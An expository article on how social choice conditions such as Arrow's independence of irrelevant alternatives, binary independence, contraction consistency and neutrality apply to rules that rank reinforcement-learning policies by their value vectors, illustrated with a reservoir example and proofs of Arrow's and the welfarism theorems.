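# Independence of irrelevant alternatives and neutrality in rules that aggregate value vectors

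## Policies, value vectors and the rules that rank them

Independence of irrelevant alternatives and neutrality are conditions on rules that combine the interests of several parties into one ranking of options. Roughly, independence makes the ranking of two options depend only on those two, and neutrality makes their names and descriptions irrelevant. Both conditions come from social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, which the economist Kenneth Arrow systematized in 1951. Arrow's rules use only each person's order of preference. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proposed rules that use numbers to represent how well each person fares under each option. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the theory that grew out of Sen's proposal.

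Researchers have since taken up the same conditions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A program that distributes vaccines or runs a reservoir affects many people, and what suits one group may harm another. Choosing among the program's possible behaviours requires a rule for weighing the groups' interests against each other.

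### From a decision process to a value vector

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a series of choices under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state and an agent takes an action. The state and the action together determine the reward for that step and the probabilities of the next state; earlier history makes no difference. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with a fixed number of steps, $H$, and write it as

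$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P$ the table of transition probabilities, $r$ the reward function and $\rho$ the probability distribution of the first state.

A policy is a complete plan of action. For every step $h$ and every state $s$ it gives the probability of each action $a$:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s).$$

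A deterministic policy puts probability one on a single action in each state, and a stochastic policy spreads it over several. The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average over one run of $H$ steps (an episode):

$$V^{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

Models without a fixed end multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor below one, which keeps their sum finite. What follows applies to models with or without a fixed end.

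Now let there be $n$ reward functions instead of one. The same policy then has $n$ values, and together they form its value vector:

$$V^{\pi} = \left(V^{\pi}(r_1), \ldots, V^{\pi}(r_n)\right).$$

With a single reward function, values rank all policies, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. With value vectors, one policy Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good in every coordinate and better in at least one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the vectors alone do not rank two policies when each is better than the other in some coordinate.

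Each coordinate belongs to a stakeholder, which may be a person, a group or an objective. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a health programme whose staff can contact only a limited number of beneficiaries at a time. One reward function favours older people, another favours people on low incomes, and a contact policy has a value under each. When someone buys a vehicle, the coordinates might be cost, speed and safety, none of which represents a separate person. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) allows both interpretations. In economics, d'Aspremont and Gevers similarly allow the numbers to be utilities, life expectancies or measures of what a person is able to do.

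A common shortcut is to merge the objectives into a single reward before learning starts. For a reservoir, an engineer might write a reward that adds points for electricity and subtracts some for dry fields and many more for a flood, then watch what the program does and adjust the numbers until it behaves acceptably. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to the engineer, when it belongs to whoever is responsible for the reservoir, and that the engineer sees only the few combinations tried. Merging at each step can also misrepresent a concern for the worst-off, because the smallest total can differ from the sum of the smallest rewards at each step. If an episode gives rewards of (1,0) at the first step and (0,1) at the second, the smaller coordinate is 0 both times, but the total is (1,1). A reward built from the step-by-step minimum would therefore add up to 0, even though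 both stakeholders end up with 1.

### Profiles and welfare rules

A profile assigns each stakeholder a utility or reward function over all the alternatives. If there are finitely many alternatives, a profile can be written as a table with a row for each alternative and a column for each stakeholder. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, let the alternatives be anything a group might want to rank, such as candidates or allocations of goods. Here the alternatives are policies. The decision process stays the same across profiles, but the reward functions change, and the value vectors change with them.

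A welfare rule gives a ranking of the alternatives for every profile. The ranking must be complete (of any two alternatives, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Economists call such a rule a "social welfare functional", a term from Sen. The rule is defined over all profiles because conditions such as independence compare its rankings in different profiles.

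The definition allows almost any rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers include a rule that ignores the profile and always returns the same ranking, and a dictatorial rule that follows one stakeholder and turns to a second only to break the first one's ties. Fewer rules have a serious following. Here $v$ denotes a value vector, and $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \ldots \le v_{(n)}$ are its coordinates sorted from worst to best.

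- The sum, or utilitarian rule, scores a vector by $v_1 + \ldots + v_n$.
- Maximin scores it by its smallest coordinate, $v_{(1)}$.
- Leximin also begins with the smallest coordinate. If two vectors tie there, it compares their second-smallest coordinates, then the third-smallest, until it finds a difference.
- Generalized Gini scores a vector by $w_1 v_{(1)} + \ldots + w_n v_{(n)}$, where the weights add up to one and satisfy $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \ldots \ge w_n \ge 0$. The weights belong to positions in the sorted list, so the largest always goes to whoever is worst off.
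- A power mean scores a vector of positive numbers by $\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$, for some fixed $p \le 1$ other than zero. Lower values of $p$ put more emphasis on the small coordinates.
- The Nash product scores a vector of positive numbers by $v_1 \times \ldots \times v_n$.

Several of these rules overlap. At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average and ranks vectors as the sum does. As $p$ approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the Nash product does, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Generalized Gini also ranges from the sum, when the weights are equal, to maximin, when all the weight is on the worst-off. The Nash product is named after John Nash, and in his theory of bargaining it is the product of each party's gains over a status quo. Mandal and Gan multiply the values themselves, which in effect sets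 the status quo at zero.

Critics of the sum usually object that a large enough gain to the other stakeholders can outweigh any loss to one. Maximin and leximin are criticized for the opposite reason: they put the slightest gain to the worst-off ahead of any loss to everyone else, provided that nobody drops below the old minimum. Generalized Gini is a compromise. Siddique and colleagues use it with strictly decreasing, positive weights so that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off stakeholder always raises the score, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this requirement the Pigou–Dalton principle. Mandal and Gan also allow equal weights and zero weights, so their family includes the sum and maximin, which are only limiting cases under the stricter definition.

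### Three policies and four rankings

Take a reservoir with two stakeholders: farmers downstream, who want water in the growing season, and residents on the shore, who want no floods. The water authority has three policies to choose from, with value vectors

A = (4, 4), B = (9, 2), C = (3, 7).

The first coordinate is the farmers' and the numbers are invented. Policy B stores water through the spring and leaves the shore exposed, C keeps the lake low, and A steers between them. No policy dominates another. The rules give these scores:

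| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 11 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Maximin | 4 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
| Leximin (sorted vectors) | (4, 4) | (2, 9) | (3, 7) | A, C, B |
| Generalized Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | C, B, A |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | C, A, B |
| Nash product | 16 | 18 | 21 | C, B, A |

Each policy comes first under at least one rule. Generalized Gini and the Nash product agree here, but the Gini scores are so close that a small change in the weights changes the ranking. If $w$ is the weight on the worse-off stakeholder, A scores 4, B scores $9 - 7w$ and C scores $7 - 4w$. B leads when $w$ is below 2/3, C leads between 2/3 and 3/4, and A leads above 3/4. Under the power means, the lead also passes from B to C, at about $p = 0.41$, and then from C to A, at about $p = -1.63$, as $p$ falls. Kim and colleagues warn that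 a small change in $p$ can produce a very different policy, and these three policies show why. Choosing a family of rules is therefore not enough to determine which policy comes first, because someone must also choose the parameter.

The example assumes that the authority must commit to one of the three policies. If it could choose between B and C by tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode, the expected totals would be (6, 4.5), which is better than A for both farmers and residents. Whether to allow such randomization depends on the setting. For example, Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random.

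The ranking of the coin toss also depends on whether maximin is applied before or after averaging over episodes. Suppose that B and C deliver exactly their stated values in every episode. Maximin applied to the expected totals gives the coin toss 4.5, ahead of A's 4. But in any single episode the worse-off stakeholder gets either 2 or 3, so the average of the per-episode minimums is 2.5, and A wins. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the expected welfare of an episode, with the geometric mean as their main example. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead holds that only the welfare of the expected totals can properly guarantee fair treatment.

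That seems too strong. It fits a reservoir that runs year after year, where good and bad seasons even out for the same people, but not someone who goes through a course of treatment once and for whom the average over many courses is no comfort. A value vector, as defined above, consists of expected totals, and from here on the rules take these totals as input.

Three mild conditions are standard in this literature. Strong Pareto requires a policy to rank strictly above any policy it dominates. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when stakeholders exchange their reward functions. Continuity requires that, for any vector $v$, the set of vectors at least as good as $v$ and the set of vectors at most as good as $v$ are both closed, so that no ranking reverses in the limit of ever smaller changes.

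Strong Pareto excludes the rule that ignores the profile. It also excludes maximin, which treats (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good, and it excludes any generalized Gini rule with a zero weight for the same reason. Anonymity excludes dictatorship. All six rules in the table satisfy anonymity, since their rankings don't depend on which value belongs to whom.

Anonymity is easier to defend when the stakeholders are people than when they are objectives. It is not obvious that electricity and flood protection deserve equal treatment, and Siddique, Weng and Zimmer explicitly assume that all their objectives count equally. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) applies the requirement directly to vectors under the name "impartiality", which means that shuffling a vector's coordinates must leave its score unchanged.

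Continuity excludes leximin. For every positive $\varepsilon$, leximin ranks $(4+\varepsilon, 4+\varepsilon)$ above (4, 9), because its smallest coordinate is larger. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the smallest coordinates tie, so leximin compares the second-smallest and ranks (4, 9) higher. Mandal and Gan state continuity differently, to suit policies. If one policy ranks between two others, some blend of the better and the worse must have the same welfare as the one in between. They blend policies by mixing how often each one visits each state and takes each action there, because mixing the action probabilities directly would not mix the values in proportion.

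This still leaves the sum, the Nash product, the power means with finite $p$ and every generalized Gini rule with positive weights, and none of the three conditions ranks A, B and C. Pareto does not rank them because no policy dominates another. Sorting the coordinates does not help, since none of the sorted vectors (4, 4), (2, 9) and (3, 7) dominates another. The remaining rules can put A, B or C first, depending on the rule and its parameter, so choosing between these rules requires further conditions.

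## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: three conditions under one name

Three different conditions are called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's concerns rankings, Sen's concerns utility numbers, and the third, from Nash's theory of bargaining, concerns choices when the set of options shrinks. A rule can satisfy one and violate another, so an argument about one may not apply to the others.

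### Arrow's condition and theorem

Arrow's profiles consist of individual rankings, with ties allowed. He left out numbers because he assumed, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), that utility is not measurable "in any sense relevant to welfare economics". In its now standard form, his independence condition requires a rule to rank x and y the same way in two profiles whenever each person orders them the same way in both. All other preferences may differ between the profiles, including how people rank a third option z relative to x and y.

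Majority voting on each pair satisfies the condition, because it only counts who prefers x to y and who prefers y to x. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, does not. With three options, each voter gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose there are five voters:

| | Three voters | Two voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
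| First profile | x, y, z | y, z, x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Second profile | x, y, z | y, x, z | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the first profile, y beats x by 7 to 6. In the second, the two voters have moved z to last place and every voter still ranks x and y in the same order, but x beats y by 8 to 7.

Arrow combined independence with four other demands. The rule must accept every possible profile of rankings, and its output must be complete and transitive. It must rank x above y whenever everyone strictly prefers x (weak Pareto). There must be no dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options and finitely many people.

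The theorem needs independence, because the Borda count meets the other four conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets independence but can fail transitivity. If three voters rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Condorcet published this cycle in 1785. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) shows that a rule satisfies independence exactly when it settles each pair by a separate vote, not necessarily by simple majority. The separate results must form a ranking in every profile, and the following proof shows that only a dictator can guarantee this.

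Call a group decisive over x against y if x ranks above y whenever all its members prefer x and everyone else prefers y.

*A group that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair.* Suppose a group is decisive over x against y. Consider a profile in which its members rank x first, y second and z third, and everyone else puts y above both x and z. The rule ranks x above y because the group is decisive, and y above z because everyone agrees, so it ranks x above z. The others may order x and z in any way, and by independence the position of y cannot affect the ranking of x and z. The rule therefore ranks x above z in every profile in which all the group's members prefer x to z. A similar profile, in which the members rank z first, x second and y third and everyone else puts both z and y above x, shows that the group is also decisive over z against y. Repeating these two steps covers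 every pair.

*A decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group.* By weak Pareto, all the voters together are decisive. We can split any decisive group of two or more into two parts and use Condorcet's profile, in which the first part ranks x > y > z, the second ranks y > z > x, and everyone else ranks z > x > y. The whole group prefers y to z, so y ranks above z. If x ranks at least as high as y, then x also ranks above z, although only the first part prefers x to z, so by independence the first part is decisive over x against z. If instead y ranks above x, only the second part prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive over y against x. Either way, a smaller group is decisive over every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

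Independence enters whenever the proof turns the outcome in a single profile into a power that holds in all of them.

### Binary independence

Binary independence adapts the condition to Sen's profiles of utility numbers. It requires a rule to rank x and y the same way in profiles $U$ and $U'$ whenever

$$U_i(x) = U'_i(x) \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(y) = U'_i(y) \quad\text{for every stakeholder } i.$$

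In the table form of a profile, the rows for x and y stay fixed and every other row may change.

Binary independence is weaker than Arrow's condition because it applies only when the numbers match, not whenever the orders do. In the reservoir example, the sum ranks B = (9, 2) above A = (4, 4), by 11 to 8. If the farmers' value for B drops from 9 to 5, the sum ranks A first, by 8 to 7, although the farmers still prefer B and the residents still prefer A. With the original values, maximin ranks A above B, but if the farmers' value for A drops from 4 to 1, it ranks B above A, again with no change in the orders. Arrow's condition prohibits both reversals. Binary independence allows them because a number in one of the two rows has changed in each case.

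Richer inputs, even verbal grades, can therefore avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an odd number of people grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", and a rule ranks the options by their median grades. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The impossibility returns if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, because the grades then carry no more information than rankings do.

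Any rule that scores each value vector by itself meets binary independence. Let $W$ be the score. The rule ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

$$W(U_1(x), \ldots, U_n(x)) \ge W(U_1(y), \ldots, U_n(y)),$$

and no number from any third option appears on either side. This covers the sum, maximin, generalized Gini, the power means and the Nash product. Leximin has no single score, but it compares two sorted vectors and needs nothing else, so it passes too. Binary independence would even let a rule treat different pairs by different standards, as long as the results formed a ranking; strong neutrality removes that freedom.

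### Contraction consistency

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by reaching an agreement. Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities, with zero for both if they fail to agree, and a solution picks one point $c(S)$ from each set $S$ of possible pairs. One of his assumptions is that if a set $T$ contains $S$, and $c(T)$ lies in $S$, then $c(S) = c(T)$. He reasoned that if two people would settle on a bargain in $S$ when all of $T$ was available, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore the bargains outside $S$, since they would not have chosen any of those.

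Nash only numbered this assumption. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, are among the later authors who call it independence of irrelevant alternatives. Unlike the other two conditions, it compares different sets of options under the same preferences:

| Condition | What stays fixed | What may change | What must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
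| Arrow's | The options, and everyone's order of x and y | All other preferences | The ranking of x and y |
| Binary independence | The options, and everyone's values at x and y | All other values | The ranking of x and y |
| Contraction consistency | Everyone's values at every option | The set, which loses options that were not chosen | The choice |

A rule that picks the highest-scoring option satisfies contraction consistency. If $x$ has the highest score in $T$, it also has the highest score in any smaller set $S$ taken from $T$ that contains $x$. If several options tie for the highest score, the same argument applies as long as the rule breaks ties in a fixed order.

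Maximin chooses A from the three reservoir policies, and the Nash product chooses C. Neither choice changes if one of the other two policies is removed. Contraction consistency alone gives no reason to prefer the Nash product to maximin, and Nash needed his other assumptions to single out the product.

Contraction consistency does not guarantee that choices come from a ranking. Peters and Wakker prove that a function that picks one point from every closed, bounded and convex set of positive vectors satisfies the condition exactly when the point picked is always the unique best under some relation between pairs of vectors. That relation can be cyclic. They construct a function for three parties that satisfies contraction consistency and never picks a dominated point, but chooses (2, 1, 1) over (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) over (2, 1, 1).

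Violations arise when an option's score depends on which other options are available. A rule that divides each stakeholder's values by that stakeholder's highest available value may change its choice when an option disappears, because the divisors change. The Borda count has the same problem if voters' points are recalculated for each set of options. In the first profile above, y wins among x, y and z, but without z, x wins because three voters prefer x and two prefer y.

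### The dead candidate

Arrow contributed to the confusion. To motivate his condition, he imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that one should delete that candidate's name from every ranking and choose among the survivors using only what remains. In this example the set of candidates shrinks while every voter's preferences stay the same, but Arrow's condition compares two preference profiles over the same candidates.

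Blin credits Charles Plott and Bengt Hansson with noticing that the example does not illustrate the condition. Blin also credits Paramesh Ray with distinguishing, in 1973, the conditions that economists and psychologists had given similar names, and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name for Arrow's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1991 article by Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman as disputing the charge against Arrow.

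A rule can satisfy one of these conditions and violate another. Suppose officials calculate Borda points once, from the full lists, and keep the resulting ranking when a candidate drops out. In the first profile, y then wins with or without z, as contraction consistency requires, but the ranking of x and y still depends on where voters put z, which violates Arrow's condition. If the officials instead recalculate the points for the remaining candidates, the choice depends only on preferences among those candidates, as Arrow wanted in his example. But removing z now changes the winner from y to x, which violates contraction consistency.

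An objection to one condition may likewise not apply to the other. Blin adapts an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak rather than spaghetti, then hears that there is also lobster and switches to spaghetti. The switch is sensible because the lobster suggests a good kitchen. The example is a counterexample to contraction consistency for a person who learns from the menu, but it has little bearing on how to combine the preferences of several people.

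Arrow's condition is also easy to misstate. Some versions require the same collective verdict on x and y whenever the same people find x at least as good as y, which the Stanford Encyclopedia points out is too strong. A cautious society might want to adopt a reform if everyone prefers it but keep the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Everyone finds the reform at least as good in both cases, so the misstated condition rules this policy out. Arrow's own condition permits it because indifference and strict preference are different orderings of the two options.

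### Whether independence is a reasonable demand

The best practical argument for binary independence is that it lets us compare two policies using only their two value vectors. A decision process with ten states, two actions and ten steps has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to evaluate before comparing two of them.

In 1963, Arrow made the related argument that people's preferences about options society cannot have are unobservable, so they should not count. This argument covers only part of what his condition excludes. The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrated this with the 2000 American presidential election. Few would object to ignoring how voters compared George W. Bush and Al Gore with Abraham Lincoln, but the condition also requires ignoring how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose supporters anyone could poll.

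Blin considers resistance to manipulation the strongest reason for Arrow's condition. In the first Borda profile, if two of the three voters who favour x falsely put y last, x wins by 6 to 5. When Condorcet complained that such manipulation was easy, Borda answered that his system was only for honest men. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that, with three or more options, every voting procedure that nobody can manipulate is dictatorial. Blin reports a one-to-one correspondence between procedures that nobody can manipulate and rules that satisfy Pareto and independence, so the condition gives full protection only if one voter dictates the outcome.

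The argument is even weaker for binary independence. The sum satisfies it, but the residents on the reservoir's shore could still get policy A chosen by reporting their value for it as 8 instead of 4, which raises A's total to 12, ahead of B's 11.

In 1952 the economist Ian Little questioned comparisons between profiles, arguing that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new collective ranking, but it need not bear any particular relation to the old one. A water authority that already knew everyone's reward function might agree. In practice, the authority has only estimates of these functions and will revise them. Binary independence then guarantees that correcting a third policy's values will not reverse a comparison between two policies whose values needed no correction.

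The main objection is that third options provide evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another. The two voters who first ranked y, z, x placed z between y and x, which suggests a wider gap between y and x than when they ranked y, x, z. Sen raised this possibility in 1987 but doubted its force, because a small gap may contain many options and a large gap none.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines a sympathetic observer who sees only people's rankings and is uncertain what each option would be like for each person. She has consistent preferences, updates her beliefs on new evidence, treats people alike and defers to them when they are unanimous. Her judgements then form a complete and transitive ranking in every profile, satisfy weak Pareto and give nobody a dictator's power, so by Arrow's theorem she must violate independence. Pearce concludes that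 rationality requires violating the condition, and that the theorem is a warning against throwing away information. On this view, people's rankings of the dead candidate may still be useful evidence about what the remaining options would be like for them, even though that candidate can no longer be chosen.

The argument shows that a reasonable observer cannot obey Arrow's condition in every profile, but not that all discarded rankings are informative or that the Borda count is the right way to draw inferences from them. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, also objects that the condition makes voting rules insensitive to the strength of preference and is stronger than necessary to stop spoilers, candidates who cannot win but take support from another candidate. He proposes replacing it with a modified condition, which the Borda count satisfies.

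Pearce exempts Nash's condition from this objection because each point in a bargaining problem already comes with utilities, so there is less to learn from the other points. The same reasoning applies to binary independence for value vectors if the numbers measure how much each stakeholder gains or loses, but the objection holds in full if they only record an order of preference.

A different objection, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, applies even when the numbers are meaningful. He considers an allocation fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and we must decide whether to move one of each fruit from Bob to Ann. With invented numbers, the value vector is (5, 5) before the transfer and (6, 4) after it. In one profile, each values the other's original basket at 5, so neither envies the other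 before the transfer, but afterwards Bob values Ann's basket at 7 and his own at 4. In another profile, Ann values Bob's original basket at 7 and her own at 5, but after the transfer each values both baskets equally. Someone who wants to avoid envy would oppose the transfer in the first profile and support it in the second. Binary independence requires the same verdict in both, because the two value vectors are the same and Ann's value for Bob's basket is her value at a different option, the one in which they swap.

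Fleurbaey proposes a weaker condition that also lets a rule use information about which options each person finds exactly as good as either of the two options being compared. His objection matters when the stakeholders are people with shares they could exchange, but not when the coordinates are the cost, speed and safety of a vehicle.

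## Neutrality, and why it leaves a single ordering of vectors

Binary independence restricts which numbers may affect a comparison, but a rule can satisfy it and still favour particular policies. Suppose a water authority ranks policies by the sum of their values and settles every tie in favour of the policy already in force. This rule satisfies binary independence because the ranking of two policies depends only on their own value vectors, but it can rank the policy in force above another with the same vector. Neutrality conditions exclude this kind of favouritism.

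### Renaming policies and renaming stakeholders

Weak neutrality requires that if policies swap values, they also swap places in the ranking. Suppose we shuffle the rows of a profile's table, so that the row of each policy x goes to a policy σ(x). If x ranked above y before the shuffle, σ(x) must rank above σ(y) after it. Kenneth May used an early version of this condition in 1952 to characterize majority voting between two options. His version required the result to reverse if every voter's preference reversed.

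Strong neutrality applies even if only two rows match. Let $U$ and $V$ be any two profiles, and suppose that

$$U_i(x) = V_i(a) \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(y) = V_i(b) \quad\text{for every stakeholder } i.$$

Then x must rank at least as high as y in $U$ exactly when a ranks at least as high as b in $V$, even if all other rows differ.

The Borda count satisfies weak neutrality, because renaming the options only renames them in the result, but it violates strong neutrality. D'Aspremont and Gevers show this with two stakeholders and the vectors x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 1). If a third option z has the vector (0, 0), both stakeholders rank it last, and x and y tie with 3 points each. If z is (0.5, 1.5), the second stakeholder ranks it between x and y, and x beats y by 3 to 2. If z is (1.5, 0.5), y wins by the same margin. The vectors of x and y are the same in all three cases, so no fixed ordering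 of vectors can reproduce all three results.

Anonymity concerns the columns of the table, which belong to stakeholders. It is independent of both neutrality conditions:

| Rule | Weak neutrality | Strong neutrality | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One stakeholder's values decide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum, with ties going to the policy in force | No | No | Yes |

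D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, compare strong neutrality with May's condition. Strong neutrality demands more in that it includes binary independence. But it does not specify how much of the numerical information a rule may use, whereas May's condition restricts a rule to the order of each person's preferences.

There is little room for a compromise between weak and strong neutrality. Suppose there are ten policies and the ranking within any nine depends only on those nine vectors. This condition is equivalent to binary independence if the rule accepts every profile, although it looks much weaker. Take two profiles that agree on eight policies. A third profile can agree with the first on those eight and the ninth, and with the second on those eight and the tenth. The eight policies then rank the same way in all three profiles,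 so their ranking depends only on their own vectors. Repeating the argument reduces the eight to seven and eventually to two. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt this proof from Julian Blau, and their later survey gives the corresponding result for neutrality.

### The welfarism theorem

Pareto indifference requires two policies to rank equally if every stakeholder has the same value under both. Weak neutrality implies this. If x and y have the same vector, exchanging their names leaves the profile unchanged, so x ranks at least as high as y exactly when y ranks at least as high as x. Since the ranking is complete, at least one of these holds, so both do.

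The welfarism theorem covers rules that accept every profile over at least three alternatives. For such a rule, the following are equivalent:

1. The rule satisfies binary independence and Pareto indifference.
2. The rule satisfies strong neutrality.
3. There is one ordering of value vectors that settles every comparison in every profile.

The third property is welfarism, a word Sen adapted from the economist John Hicks. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived a single ordering from binary independence and strong Pareto. Morreau and Weymark credit Sen with the version that needs only Pareto indifference. They credit Peter Hammond with showing that the first and third statements are equivalent.

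*From the first statement to the second.* Let x and y have the vectors $u$ and $v$ in profile $U$, and let a and b have the same two vectors in profile $V$. Build a third profile $W$ in which x matches a and y matches b:

| Profile | x | y | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | $u$ | $v$ | anything | anything |
| $W$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u$ | $v$ |
| $V$ | anything | anything | $u$ | $v$ |

Suppose x ranks at least as high as y in $U$. By binary independence, it also does so in $W$. Pareto indifference implies that a and x are ranked equally in $W$, as are b and y, so a ranks at least as high as b in $W$ by transitivity. By binary independence, the same is true in $V$. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

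If a is y and b is x, this $W$ may be impossible, because each policy would need two vectors. We can then use a third policy z and replace one policy at a time, going from the pair (x, y) to (z, y), then to (z, x) and then to (y, x). The argument above covers each step. If the pairs overlap in only one policy, two replacements are enough.

The second statement implies the first. Setting a = x and b = y in strong neutrality gives binary independence. Strong neutrality also implies weak neutrality, which gives Pareto indifference.

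*The second statement implies the third.* We rank vector $u$ at least as high as $v$ if some policy with vector $u$ ranks at least as high as some policy with vector $v$ in some profile. By strong neutrality, the result is the same for every other choice of policies with these vectors and every other profile in which they occur. The resulting relation is complete, and it is transitive because any three vectors can occur together in one profile, where the policies' ranking is transitive. Conversely, a rule that ranks policies only by a fixed ordering of their vectors must rank any two pairs with the same vectors the same way.

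The theorem requires at least three alternatives. With only two policies, an authority could choose y if its vector dominates that of the existing policy x, declare a tie if the vectors are equal, and keep x otherwise. This rule satisfies binary independence and Pareto indifference but favours x. A third policy z makes this impossible. If x = (1, 2) beats y = (2, 1), then z = (1, 2) must also beat y = (2, 1). The replacements in the proof then show that y = (1, 2) must beat x = (2, 1), whereas the two-policy rule would keep x.

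The proof also relies on transitivity. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, argues that a planner can care only about welfare without ranking the options. In a case he cites from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, a planner can prevent one death, spare a hundred thousand people a moderate impairment, or spare a billion people a very slight one. Voorhoeve suggests helping the hundred thousand when all three options are available, but helping the billion when the death can't be prevented. These choices violate contraction consistency, although they depend only on how well off people would be. Nebel proves that choices within a profile depend only on welfare if and only if they treat options with the same welfare distribution alike and meet two consistency conditions. These conditions apply only when the added or removed options have the same welfare distributions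 as other options.

The requirement that every profile can occur is harder to meet in a decision process, because the value of a mixed policy depends on the values of the policies it mixes. The last part of the proof works as long as any three vectors can occur together in some profile.

All six kinds of rule in the reservoir example satisfy both strong neutrality and binary independence, because each applies one fixed ordering of vectors to every profile. The power means and the Nash product do so on positive vectors, for which the theorem also holds. Objecting to maximin or generalized Gini therefore requires a condition other than these two.

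Neither condition requires a rule to treat stakeholders equally. For example, a rule that counts the farmers' values twice satisfies both. Adding anonymity forces the ordering to ignore who has which value. Suppose x is (9, 2) and y is (2, 9), and the two stakeholders exchange reward functions. Now x is (2, 9) and y is (9, 2), so strong neutrality requires their ranking to reverse. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same, so x and y must tie.

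### Weak Pareto in place of Pareto indifference

Arrow's theorem uses weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option. In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts studied what remains of welfarism if weak Pareto replaces Pareto indifference. He stated that, with binary independence, an unrestricted domain and a mild continuity condition, there is a continuous function $W$ that rises whenever all coordinates rise and satisfies

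$$W(U(x)) > W(U(y)) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{x ranks above y}.$$

If the two scores are equal, this weak welfarism doesn't determine the ranking, so a rule can break ties in $W$ by other means. Leximin fits the theorem with $W$ as the minimum, because it departs from maximin only to break ties. A rule that ranks policies by the sum and breaks ties in favor of the policy in force also fits, even though its tie-breaker doesn't depend on anyone's values.

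Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, finds that Roberts's continuity condition is too weak. The condition requires that, for any profile and any small margin, some other profile gives the same ranking with every value lower by less than the margin. Hammond constructs a rule for two people that meets this condition and all the others but jumps at (0, 0). Under this rule, (9, −6) and (10, −5) rank above (0, 0) but below (ε, ε) for every positive ε. Any continuous $W$ that fits the rule must give both vectors the same score as (0, 0), because (ε, ε) comes arbitrarily close to (0, 0). But $W$ must also score (10, −5) higher than (9, −6), because both people are better off there, so no continuous $W$ fits the rule.

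Hammond's replacement condition makes the theorem valid. It requires, for every margin ε, a loss δ that works for all profiles and pairs. Whenever x ranks above y, x must still rank above y in some profile where everyone's value for x has fallen by more than δ and nobody's value for y has fallen by as much as ε. This condition holds if adding one constant to every value never changes the ranking. It may fail when values can be positive or negative and the only guarantee is that rescaling each person's values leaves the ranking unchanged.

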